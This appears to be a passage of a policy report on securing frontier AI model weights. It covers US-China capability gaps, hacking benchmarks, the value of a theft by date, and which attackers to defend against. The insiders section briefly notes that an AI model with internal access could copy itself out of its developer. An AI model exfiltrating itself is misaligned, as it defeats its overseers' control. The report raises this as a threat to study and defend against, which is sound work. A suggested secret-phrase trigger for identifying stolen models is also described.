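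Ding's history is persuasive about offices, factories and armies. It matters less for a hacking unit or a research laboratory, which can use a better model without waiting for the rest of the country to adopt it. Weight security protects an advantage in those places, but it won't win customers abroad. It may even make winning them harder, because every foreign data center that runs an American model holds another copy to guard.

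### How much of China's progress is its own

American officials often talk as if Chinese developers mostly copy American models. If that is true, stopping the copying should widen the American lead. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers whose models he said relied on theft. In September three American security agencies warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, according to *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026).

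Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions for fraud but thinks Washington overstates how much of China's progress comes from distillation. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in how the company trained it, and counts Moonshot's work on swarms of AI agents as homegrown. Stopping distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. The USCC paper adds that Chinese developers invented some training methods that the whole industry now uses. A hawkish CNAS commentary from September 2026 accepts that part of the success is real ingenuity but also credits much of it to distillation, noting that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has introduced itself as Anthropic's Claude.

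Even if the hawks are right about distillation, that doesn't show that American companies need better weight security. Distillation uses a model's answers, which a company can collect through fraudulent accounts while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Anthropic says Chinese developers stay close by illicitly accessing restricted chips and by using such accounts to access American models, neither of which involves stolen weights. The case for weight security depends on what China might steal in the future or might already have stolen without anyone noticing.

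China's own talent limits how long security can preserve a lead, because Chinese developers will keep improving even without stealing anything. It also makes each theft more harmful, since skilled engineers can put a stolen model to use sooner. Greenblatt accepted both points and concluded that a stronger Chinese industry made security somewhat less appealing but still very important before anyone builds superintelligence.

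### How the policy goes wrong

A company can easily guard its released products well but leave its internal models and research code exposed if its security rules apply only from the day a model goes on sale. An auditor can check for this in the same way as for late protection of dangerous models, by comparing the day employees first used the model for research with the day it was secured. A gap of months would mean the model was easiest to steal when it was most valuable to China.

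Auditors should check the security of research code separately from that of weights. Aschenbrenner cites an indictment in which prosecutors allege that a Google employee copied source code into a notes app on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. No protection on the weights would have stopped that. Dean (2025) gives weights and algorithmic secrets separate security levels in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*. Separate ratings would expose a company that had secured its weights but left its methods on ordinary laptops. Auditors should also rate the data centers that serve customers, which Aschenbrenner feared would get less protection than those used for training, even though they hold the same weights.

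If Chinese models catch up, officials may also blame theft and tighten security when the cause was distillation or good research. To help identify theft, Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious model. This works if the thief publishes the model or sells access to it, but not if a government keeps it for its own use. Officials would therefore also need evidence from intrusions and test attacks.

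Nevo's approach has its own weakness, because nobody may ever use the option. The government could pay for secure buildings and tools while companies keep their most valuable models elsewhere, because moving them is inconvenient and no one has said when they must. It would help to agree beforehand on a trigger for the move, such as the first model that doubles the speed of AI research. A rehearsal would then show whether the company could move such a model in days or would need months.

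## Measuring how long a secured model stays ahead of Chinese open-weight models

The benefit of securing an American model depends on how soon anyone can download an equally good Chinese open-weight model. In 2026, testers estimated this gap at anywhere from about six weeks to about eight months, and much of the disagreement comes from what they chose to compare.

### How testers calculate a gap in months

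Most estimates are backward-looking. The tester takes the score of the best Chinese model, finds when an American model first reached the same score, and counts the months between the two release dates. For a forward-looking estimate, the tester starts with an American model and measures how long a Chinese one takes to match it, which usually requires a forecast. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both gaps in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, using Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. By the backward-looking measure, K3 was about five months behind on a general index of ability. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 expected Chinese developers to need 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, or about nine if Moonshot kept up its recent pace.

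A Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Testers therefore either bound the lag using the American models that score just above and below the Chinese model, or draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the time between the lines. Trend lines depend less on the latest releases, but they can hide a real change of pace.

Many testers also have to combine results from several benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which tests models for the US government, borrows a method from exam scoring called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

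p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

Without a step like this, a small difference in scores can hide a long gap in time. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. That month, CAISI was testing a Chinese model that it later placed eight months behind.

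### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the choice of benchmarks

CAISI tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In May it concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old.

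V4 Pro finished 460 points behind OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, which means GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time. Most of that gap came from three of the nine benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 32 percent to GPT-5.5's 71 on hacking challenges, 44 to 78 on rewriting programs in another language, and 46 to 79 on abstract puzzles. On the other six benchmarks, it scored within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5.

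Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that those three benchmarks have too much influence. CAISI gave V4 Pro only some of the hacking challenges and estimated the rest statistically. The program-rewriting test is private, and CAISI scored the puzzles differently from the public leaderboard. It also ran every model in the same simple setup, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use. Brand and Lambert note that on a general index from the research group Epoch AI, the gap between open and closed models has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1. Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

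The criticism of the hacking score is fair, because hacking counts for a fifth of CAISI's total. The complaint about the three benchmarks is weaker. All the leading models scored above 90 percent on the mathematics tests, so those tests could hardly have shown much of a gap. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and developers can't train on tests they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of public and private benchmarks, found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the private testers may have used hosting services that ran the Chinese models badly, but CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. Better coding tools might shorten the eight-month gap, although they would help the American models too.

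### Kimi K3 and the lead that seemed to vanish

Two months later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said the commanding American lead was gone, after Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk, who had earlier argued that Washington exaggerates Chinese copying, thought K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month American lead.

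Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, in which K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and the newer Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 noticed that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and that none tested hacking, biology or chemistry.

The estimated lag also depended on the index. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short coding problems. On that index, scaling01 put K3 about a month and a half behind by the nearest-model method and three months behind by trend line. On Epoch AI's index, which accounts for how difficult and informative each benchmark is, the figures were about five and six months. K3 also did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on a set of hard mathematics problems.

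A week after K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint test of its hacking ability. One part, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each step it completes between triggering a flaw and taking full control of the program. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. K3 never gained full control, while the American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

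The testers had switched off the American developers' filters, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

Although K3 scored less than half as high, a rough comparison puts it three to five months behind at writing exploits. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 41 percent on the same benchmark. K3 scored lower than that but beat GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February. The two rounds of tests weren't identical, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in one and 24 percent in the other. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did better on standard tests, since Anthropic's filters would keep advanced hacking out of any answers that Moonshot copied.

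### The gap in hacking ability

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides the most consistent measurements. It put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts per model. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as American models four months older. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack alone. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

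In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) takes the difference as a sign that open-weight models handle unfamiliar work less well than their scores suggest. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Both figures are useful to defenders. A skilled criminal who wants help with single steps may get it from an open-weight model after about four months, but a novice who needs the model to run the whole attack probably has to wait longer.

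In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI said in July that it couldn't tell from its results whether open-weight models would repeat them. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, though neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so it was four months behind at its release and five when anyone could download it. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the hacking ability of openly available models has risen. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a similar gap in hacking ability, 6 to 7 months.

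| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
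| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, two general indexes | 1.5 to 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, simulated networks | 4 to 5 months |

The date of a measurement can matter as much as the method. When K3.1 Pro came out, Artificial Analysis expected its weights to cut the gap between the best open and closed models on the firm's index from 12 points to 3, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). An official who checked only in October would have thought the lead was almost over. Six weeks after the release, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind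 the top closed models, most likely because newer American models had come out since.

### What a theft gains, by date

For a single theft, the sum is simple. Take the number of months between a model's release and the arrival of an equally good open-weight model, and subtract the number of months between the release and the theft. What remains is how much earlier the thief gets the capability. If the theft happens before release, the months before release are added on, assuming that the model is already finished. With AISI's range of 4 to 7 months, the results are:

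| Time of theft | Gain if open-weight models take 4 months | Gain if they take 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | 7 months | 10 months |
| Release day | 4 months | 7 months |
| Three months after release | 1 month | 4 months |
| Six months after release | None | 1 month |

In the case of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's employees had access to a version from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on April 7. K3 couldn't match Mythos Preview on the simulated company network, so the first open-weight model at its level in hacking was probably K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in late February would therefore have had it more than eight months before an open-weight equivalent came out, and someone who stole it on the day of the announcement would have had it about seven months before.

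A thief also needs time to get the model running, which reduces the time saved by stealing it. But an intruder who stays inside the network can copy each new model as it appears, keeping the lag close to zero for as long as the access lasts. Protecting one important release therefore achieves little if the developer fails to detect the intruder.

The end date depends on the goal. Someone trying to preserve an American lead should count until a Chinese developer has an equally good model, even a private one, while someone trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading should count until anyone can download such a model, whatever country it comes from. For K3.1 Pro the two dates were only weeks apart. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, the dates could be years apart, and American weights would remain worth guarding against criminals long after China had caught up.

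### Whether a short gap makes security less valuable

A China hawk can draw opposite conclusions from a gap of 4 to 7 months. One is that stolen weights have little value, because China will have an equally good model within months, and the money spent on securing them would do more good elsewhere. The other is that a country with such a short lead should protect all of it, since one theft on release day would erase its lead in that model.

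Both arguments can be right, because the first is about how many months are at stake and the second is about how much each month is worth, which rises when AI improves faster. AISI's estimates for hacking tasks allow a rough check. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, the gap of 6 to 10 months meant that the best closed models could complete tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models could. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, at which a gap of 4 to 7 months means tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. So the gap in months shrank, while the difference in what the models could do stayed about the same or grew a little.

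This supports the second argument as it applies to hacking, but less strongly as it applies to the economy, where new technology spreads slowly. Both arguments suggest guarding unreleased models first, which is the order used in the table. They differ mainly over the total budget and how much to spend on a model that has been on sale for six months.

### What defenders can do with the time

For the nonproliferation goal, the gap gives defenders what AISI calls advance notice. They had about five months between the release of Mythos 5 and the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights. If someone had stolen Mythos 5's weights on release day and put them online, defenders would have had no notice.

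A software company with five months' notice could shorten the wait between writing a security fix and delivering it to users. Firefox's security fixes, for example, are public before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years needs a different plan, such as disconnecting the most vulnerable machines from the internet.

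Clark observes that most AI safety policy relies on control over a few companies, so defenders will have to rely more on preparation as open-weight models improve. To prepare, they need the forward-looking gap, and they should plan for the early end of the range. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in general ability around December 23, with a 90 percent interval from early November to late February. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, near the start of that interval, and the model had already matched the later Mythos 5 at hacking, so a water utility that had planned around the December date would have been late.

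### Where the figures mislead

A developer that chooses its own benchmarks will usually look closer to the frontier than it is. Estimates of how far the same model trailed the frontier differed by six months between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's. American testers can have a stake in the results too. Clark, who suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to do well on benchmarks, co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot. The best protection is to fix the list of tests in advance and keep some of them private, as CAISI did with V4 Pro. Policymakers should stop relying on a developer's own figures if they consistently show a lag several months shorter than such tests do.

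Nearly all the estimates compare public models, not the unreleased ones that a spy would most want. AISI points out that Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's most capable model. In July, scaling01 suspected that American developers were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty over the models' hacking and weapons-related abilities, which would make the American lead look shorter than it was. Chinese companies may be holding back too. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities, so the company may be able to build a better hacking model than the one AISI tested. The US government could measure how far unreleased American models are ahead of public ones by asking developers to run CAISI's tests on each internal model when employees first start using it.

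The gap in one field is also a poor guide to the gap in another. GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking, while K3 was close to the frontier in web page design and seven months or more behind in hard mathematics. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. None of the estimates in the table measures how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, so an official worried mainly about biological weapons has no reliable figure for how much time security provides to prepare. If the official relied on the estimate of 4 to 7 months for hacking, a vaccine or screening program could start too late.

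Officials can catch some of these errors by writing down, when a dangerous closed model appears, the month they expect an open-weight model to match it on a named test. If open-weight models keep catching up sooner than predicted, officials' defenses are behind schedule. If they keep taking longer, officials may be undervaluing the weights of models already on sale.

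## Choosing which attackers to defend against

Different attackers have different reasons to steal a model that stays four to seven months ahead of its open-weight equivalents. A ransomware gang could use that lead to break into hospitals, while a Chinese developer could use it to train a better model. No company can defend equally well against every attacker, so someone has to decide which thefts matter most. RAND's attacker classes don't settle this, because they sort attackers by skill and money rather than by what they would do with the weights. RAND also warned against leaving the decision entirely to a company's security team, since one team's unusual view of the threats could affect people far outside the company.

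### Criminals, and the terrorists who might buy from them

Opportunistic criminals want quick money, and many of them wouldn't set out to steal a model. But one who broke into a company's network and found a weights file might demand a ransom, try to sell the file or post it online to show off. Stopping these criminals is a middling priority for nonproliferation. Each has little chance against a competent security team, but there are many of them, and anyone can download a file once it is posted online. They matter less for protecting the national lead, though Chinese developers could download a leaked file too.

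Organized crime has more skill and wants a steady income. A syndicate could use stolen weights to find software flaws for ransomware attacks, run scams without filters, or sell copies. The intruders at Fireworks AI apparently just planned to resell access to AI services. But the incentive to steal weights is growing, according to an Anthropic risk report summarized in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As developers check their customers more strictly and make their models' answers harder to copy, unrestricted use through an ordinary account becomes harder to get, which makes theft more attractive. The nonproliferation goal therefore puts syndicates near the top of the list of attackers to defend against, while for the national lead they matter mainly as possible suppliers to Beijing.

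Terrorists would be among the most dangerous holders of model weights, but they are probably the least able to steal them, so they would have to buy a copy or download a leaked one. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes two dangers. Individuals or small groups with few resources could make a known chemical or biological weapon, or a better-funded team, perhaps with expert help, could make a new one capable of far more damage than COVID-19. By August, Anthropic rated both risks as low. But its safeguards against the first include its filters and its protection of the weights, and neither would stop a group that already had a stolen copy. Only the nonproliferation goal ranks terrorists highly, and keeping weights from them means stopping the people who would sell or leak the weights.

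### Insiders

Employees and contractors may steal weights for money, out of anger, to make a political point, or because a foreign government is threatening their families. They could pass the weights to anyone, so stopping them is a high priority for both goals. An AI system could also act as an insider, because developers give their models extensive access to internal systems. Anthropic assesses the danger that a model could copy itself out of the company.

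In May 2025, Anthropic published an account of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, in which it promised strong controls against "basic" insiders and left "sophisticated" ones out of scope. The distinction is mainly about access. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process the weights, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request it for a limited time. The standard therefore does not cover the employees best placed to steal the weights. According to the policy's version history from Anthropic (2026), the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until May 2025.

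Anthropic still restricts access to weights for the employees it left out of the attackers it chose to defend against. An employee who wants access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the permission expires automatically. These controls should work better against one employee acting alone than against two working together.

Contractors can be a problem too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a few people at companies that label data for Anthropic gained unauthorized use of its models. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned about the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights.

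In October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

AI companies now treat their own staff as a serious risk. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its employees. Meta keeps other staff out of the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Hawks are more likely than safety advocates to want special vetting of foreign staff, a contested measure that wouldn't catch an American who leaks out of conviction.

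### Russia, North Korea and Iran

Russia would want to steal a model for spying, sabotage and propaganda, and its intelligence services could make a serious attempt. CyberScoop (2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted a Russian-aligned espionage campaign that used Claude against more than 20 organizations. Anthropic couldn't have done so if the spies had been running a stolen copy. Russia ranks high under the nonproliferation goal because it is hostile and capable, but lower under the national-lead goal because it has no AI industry that could use the weights to overtake the United States. It could still trade the weights to China for something it needs more.

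North Korea's hackers mostly want money. The FBI blamed them for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The country has also placed workers under false identities at many American companies. Constantin reports that before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it warned investors that people with false identities had applied for jobs there and would probably continue to. Such applicants could come from any country.

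Iran would more likely use a model to hack and monitor its opponents. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists Iran, Yemen, China and Russia among the countries that Anthropic tied to misuse of its models. Neither Iran nor North Korea has many advanced chips, but a hacking unit needs to run only a few copies of a model. Defending against both countries is a high priority for nonproliferation but a low priority for keeping the national lead.

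### Chinese intelligence

China's intelligence services might want weights to help Chinese developers catch up, to improve their own hacking, or to learn what American models can do. They are also among the attackers most likely to succeed. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) reports that American officials suspect hackers tied to China of using AI tools to breach several federal agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. A private company shouldn't assume that it is harder to break into than those agencies.

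The companies also have more to steal than before. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that both had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. Both say the weaknesses they found pose no immediate threat to the public, but a spy who couldn't find that software might steal the model that helped write it instead.

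Some Chinese spying on the AI field has a purpose other than stealing model weights. The security firm Proofpoint found that a China-aligned group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and two former American officials to get into the email accounts of AI policy experts. The group targeted fewer than ten people, according to Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*. Proofpoint concluded that the group wanted to know how the United States makes policy and was not trying to steal technology. China has repeatedly denied American hacking allegations. The campaign is good evidence that Chinese spies follow American AI closely, but it doesn't show that they tried to take anyone's weights.

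Chinese intelligence is by far the most important attacker to defend against when the goal is to preserve the national lead. It ranks somewhat lower for nonproliferation, because China already has strong models and weapons programs, so a stolen model would add less to the harm it could do, and because its government has a great deal to lose from a catastrophe. Chinese intelligence still ranks fairly high because it is so likely to succeed in stealing the weights, and because China might use them to rush out a more dangerous successor.

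### Rival firms

A competitor with stolen weights could skip months of expensive work. The leading American companies already have models about as good as each other's, so a theft between them would add little danger and wouldn't change the national lead. A theft by a company with weak safeguards would matter more for nonproliferation.

A theft by a Chinese company would be much more serious. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Such copying relies on a model's answers, but a company willing to do it might also accept stolen weights from someone else. To a hawk, that would be about as bad as theft by the Chinese state. If the company then published an open-weight model built on the stolen one, it would also greatly set back nonproliferation.

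Google and Microsoft develop AI, but they also run Anthropic's models in their data centers, so they have a competitor's weights on their own machines. The ASL-3 standard covers corporate espionage teams but not sophisticated insiders, so whether it covers a cloud company's employee depends on which of these the employee counts as. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* raises the question of who is an insider and disputes whether Anthropic meets its own standard. Anthropic requires its partners to have security equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders, but an outsider can't easily check that they do.

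### How each goal ranks them

The rankings below combine how likely each attacker is to get the weights with how much harm would follow. They are rough judgments that assume a developer with average security for the industry.

| Attacker | What it wants | What it could do with the weights | Rank for nonproliferation | Rank for the national lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic criminals | Quick money, attention | Demand a ransom, sell them, post them online | Medium | Low, unless they post the file |
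| Organized crime | Steady income | Hack, run scams, sell copies | High | Low to medium, as a supplier |
| Terrorist buyers | Mass harm | Get help with weapons or attacks | High, through whoever supplies them | Low |
| Insiders | Money, revenge, a cause, relief from threats | Pass them to anyone | High | High |
| Russia | Intelligence, sabotage | Hack, spread propaganda, trade them | High | Low to medium |
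| North Korea and Iran | Money, power over opponents | Steal funds, hack, watch dissidents | High | Low |
| Chinese intelligence | Parity with the United States, intelligence | Help Chinese developers, hack, build a successor | Medium to high | Highest |
| Rival firms | A cheaper way to catch up | Copy methods, train their own models | Low if careful, medium if careless | Low if American, very high if Chinese |

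### Where the threat models part

For nonproliferation, the least secure developer matters most, so the priority is a decent minimum of security at every firm with a dangerous model. Preserving a national lead mainly means keeping the best models from one adversary, so the strongest possible defense at the one or two leading companies matters more.

If a company's best model is a year behind the frontier but could help someone attack a power grid, a safety advocate would want the company to be able to stop a crime syndicate from stealing the weights. A China hawk would have little reason to care, since China already has models as good.

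Anthropic's 2025 standard doesn't cover attacks by state programs that specifically target the company, on the grounds that testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase those programs' ability to do harm. That is a good reason if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, but not if the aim is to preserve the American lead, because China could gain commercially from a model that did nothing to improve its weapons.

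The goals conflict less at the leading companies, where defenses strong enough to stop China would also stop criminals. Each company largely pays for its own security, so the goals compete less for money than for expert help from the government. Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council, wants the government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist advice, according to Mehta. A hawk would send the experts to OpenAI and Anthropic first, while a safety advocate might send them to the least secure company that has a dangerous model.

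### Two upgrades compared

Suppose an official can pay for only one of two security upgrades at a company. The numbers here are invented. With upgrade A, the yearly chance that criminals steal the weights falls from 20 to 10 percent. With upgrade B, the yearly chance that the Chinese state steals them falls from 30 to 15 percent. The value of each upgrade is the drop in probability multiplied by the loss that theft would cause.

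A safety advocate might put the loss at 10 if criminals get the weights and 6 if China does. Upgrade A is then worth 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 and upgrade B is worth 0.15 × 6 = 0.9, so the advocate narrowly prefers A. A hawk might put the losses at 3 and 10, which makes A worth 0.3 and B worth 1.5, so the hawk prefers B. The two officials choose different upgrades even though they agree on every probability. A is the better choice whenever theft by criminals would be more than one and a half times as bad as theft by China.

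This changes if criminals sell stolen weights to China. Suppose they do so half the time. Before any upgrade, China then has a 30 percent chance of stealing the weights and a 10 percent chance of buying them. If the two are independent, its chance of getting them by at least one route is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 37 percent. Upgrade A cuts that to 33.5 percent and also halves the harm that criminals do themselves. Upgrade B cuts it to 23.5 percent.

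| How often criminals sell to China | Safety advocate: A | Safety advocate: B | Hawk: A | Hawk: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Half the time | 1.21 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| Always | 1.42 | 0.72 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

If criminals sell stolen weights to China, defending against criminals (A) becomes more valuable to both officials. Defending against Chinese spies (B) becomes less valuable, because keeping them out achieves less if China can buy the weights. At equal cost, the hawk still prefers B, even if criminals always sell. If criminals never sell to China, A gives the hawk more per dollar only if it costs less than a fifth as much as B. If they always sell, A is the better value as long as it costs less than about five-sixths as much. Defenses against criminals are generally much cheaper than defenses against a state, so a hawk who expects criminals to sell weights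 to China often has good reason to start with A.

### What the leading companies can stop today

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. If the ratings are right, the two companies roughly meet the minimum for the nonproliferation goal but fall far short of the level required for the national-lead goal.

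Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said they could do much more and that someone should make them do it. She also saw a mismatch between the risks the companies talk about and what they spend on security. That complaint fits an older figure for Anthropic, which in May 2025 had 5.2 percent of its employees working on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent that its standard called for.

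Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, because an outsider can miss both strengths and weaknesses. Reuters couldn't verify the newspaper's report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also points out that the rating covers each company as a whole. An unreleased research model could therefore be better or worse protected than the company overall.

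However, Anthropic agrees with its critics on the main point. In its August risk report, it conceded that its protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws, and said that no frontier developer can yet stop them. It expects the problem to get harder because new computing sites give attackers more places to try, and AI improves attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defenses. The report lists ten security measures, including limits on how fast data can leave. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of them in the public version without saying which six.

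Even small groups have broken into leading AI companies. In September, researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI and reached private code. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes this as security testing. In October, the startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no weights or source code. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for such tests, which Cathedral disputed.

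Code and messages are easier to reach than weights, so the two break-ins don't show that a small firm could steal a frontier model. But code can reveal how a company trains its models. Salary records and private messages could also help a spy choose which employee to approach.

The break-ins also support the broader claim in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals. In one case, Chinese undergraduates ran what CyberScoop calls an "exploit foundry", which produced ways to attack software. The attackers in the report's cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. The evidence covers only attackers Anthropic caught, but it suggests that criminals can now attempt attacks that once took a larger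 team. A minimum standard based on what criminals could do in 2024 is therefore probably too low. Raising it would also bring the defenses meant for nonproliferation closer to the ones hawks want.

### Signs of a poor choice

A company may say that it fears China but test its defenses only against criminals. Suppose it hires a security firm to attack its network for two weeks, without help from an employee. If the attack fails, the company has learned something useful about its defenses against criminal syndicates but very little about its defenses against the Chinese state, which could spend years on an attack and recruit someone inside. An official can find out which attackers the test covered by asking how much time, money and access the testers were given, and which kind of attacker they were told to imitate.

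The opposite mistake is to concentrate on spies while ordinary thieves keep getting in elsewhere. The sign would be repeated successful intrusions by small groups at developers with dangerous models, even as the two leaders passed harder and harder tests. Officials could keep a shared record of serious intrusions and near misses, sorted by type of attacker. If most came from a type that the policy ranks low, officials would need to reconsider the ranking. They should also record what the attacker was after. Someone who mistook the impersonation of policy experts for an attempt to steal weights might spend money on storage when think tanks needed safer email.

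A company can also keep an attacker out of scope after its original reason no longer applies. In 2025, Anthropic expected tests to confirm that its model would be of little help to a hostile state. Its later models are far better at hacking, which states want help with. By August 2026, Anthropic explained the exclusion by saying that no frontier developer could stop the most capable states. That may well be true, but a theft that nobody can prevent could still do great harm. A security policy should give a reason for excluding each attacker and say which new capability would require the company to reconsider.

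## Choosing what to protect besides the weights

An attacker who can't reach a model's weights may try to learn how the developer trained it, collect its answers, or secretly alter it. A security budget therefore has to cover not only the weights but also the algorithmic insights behind them, the model's outputs, and its integrity.

### Who can use each asset

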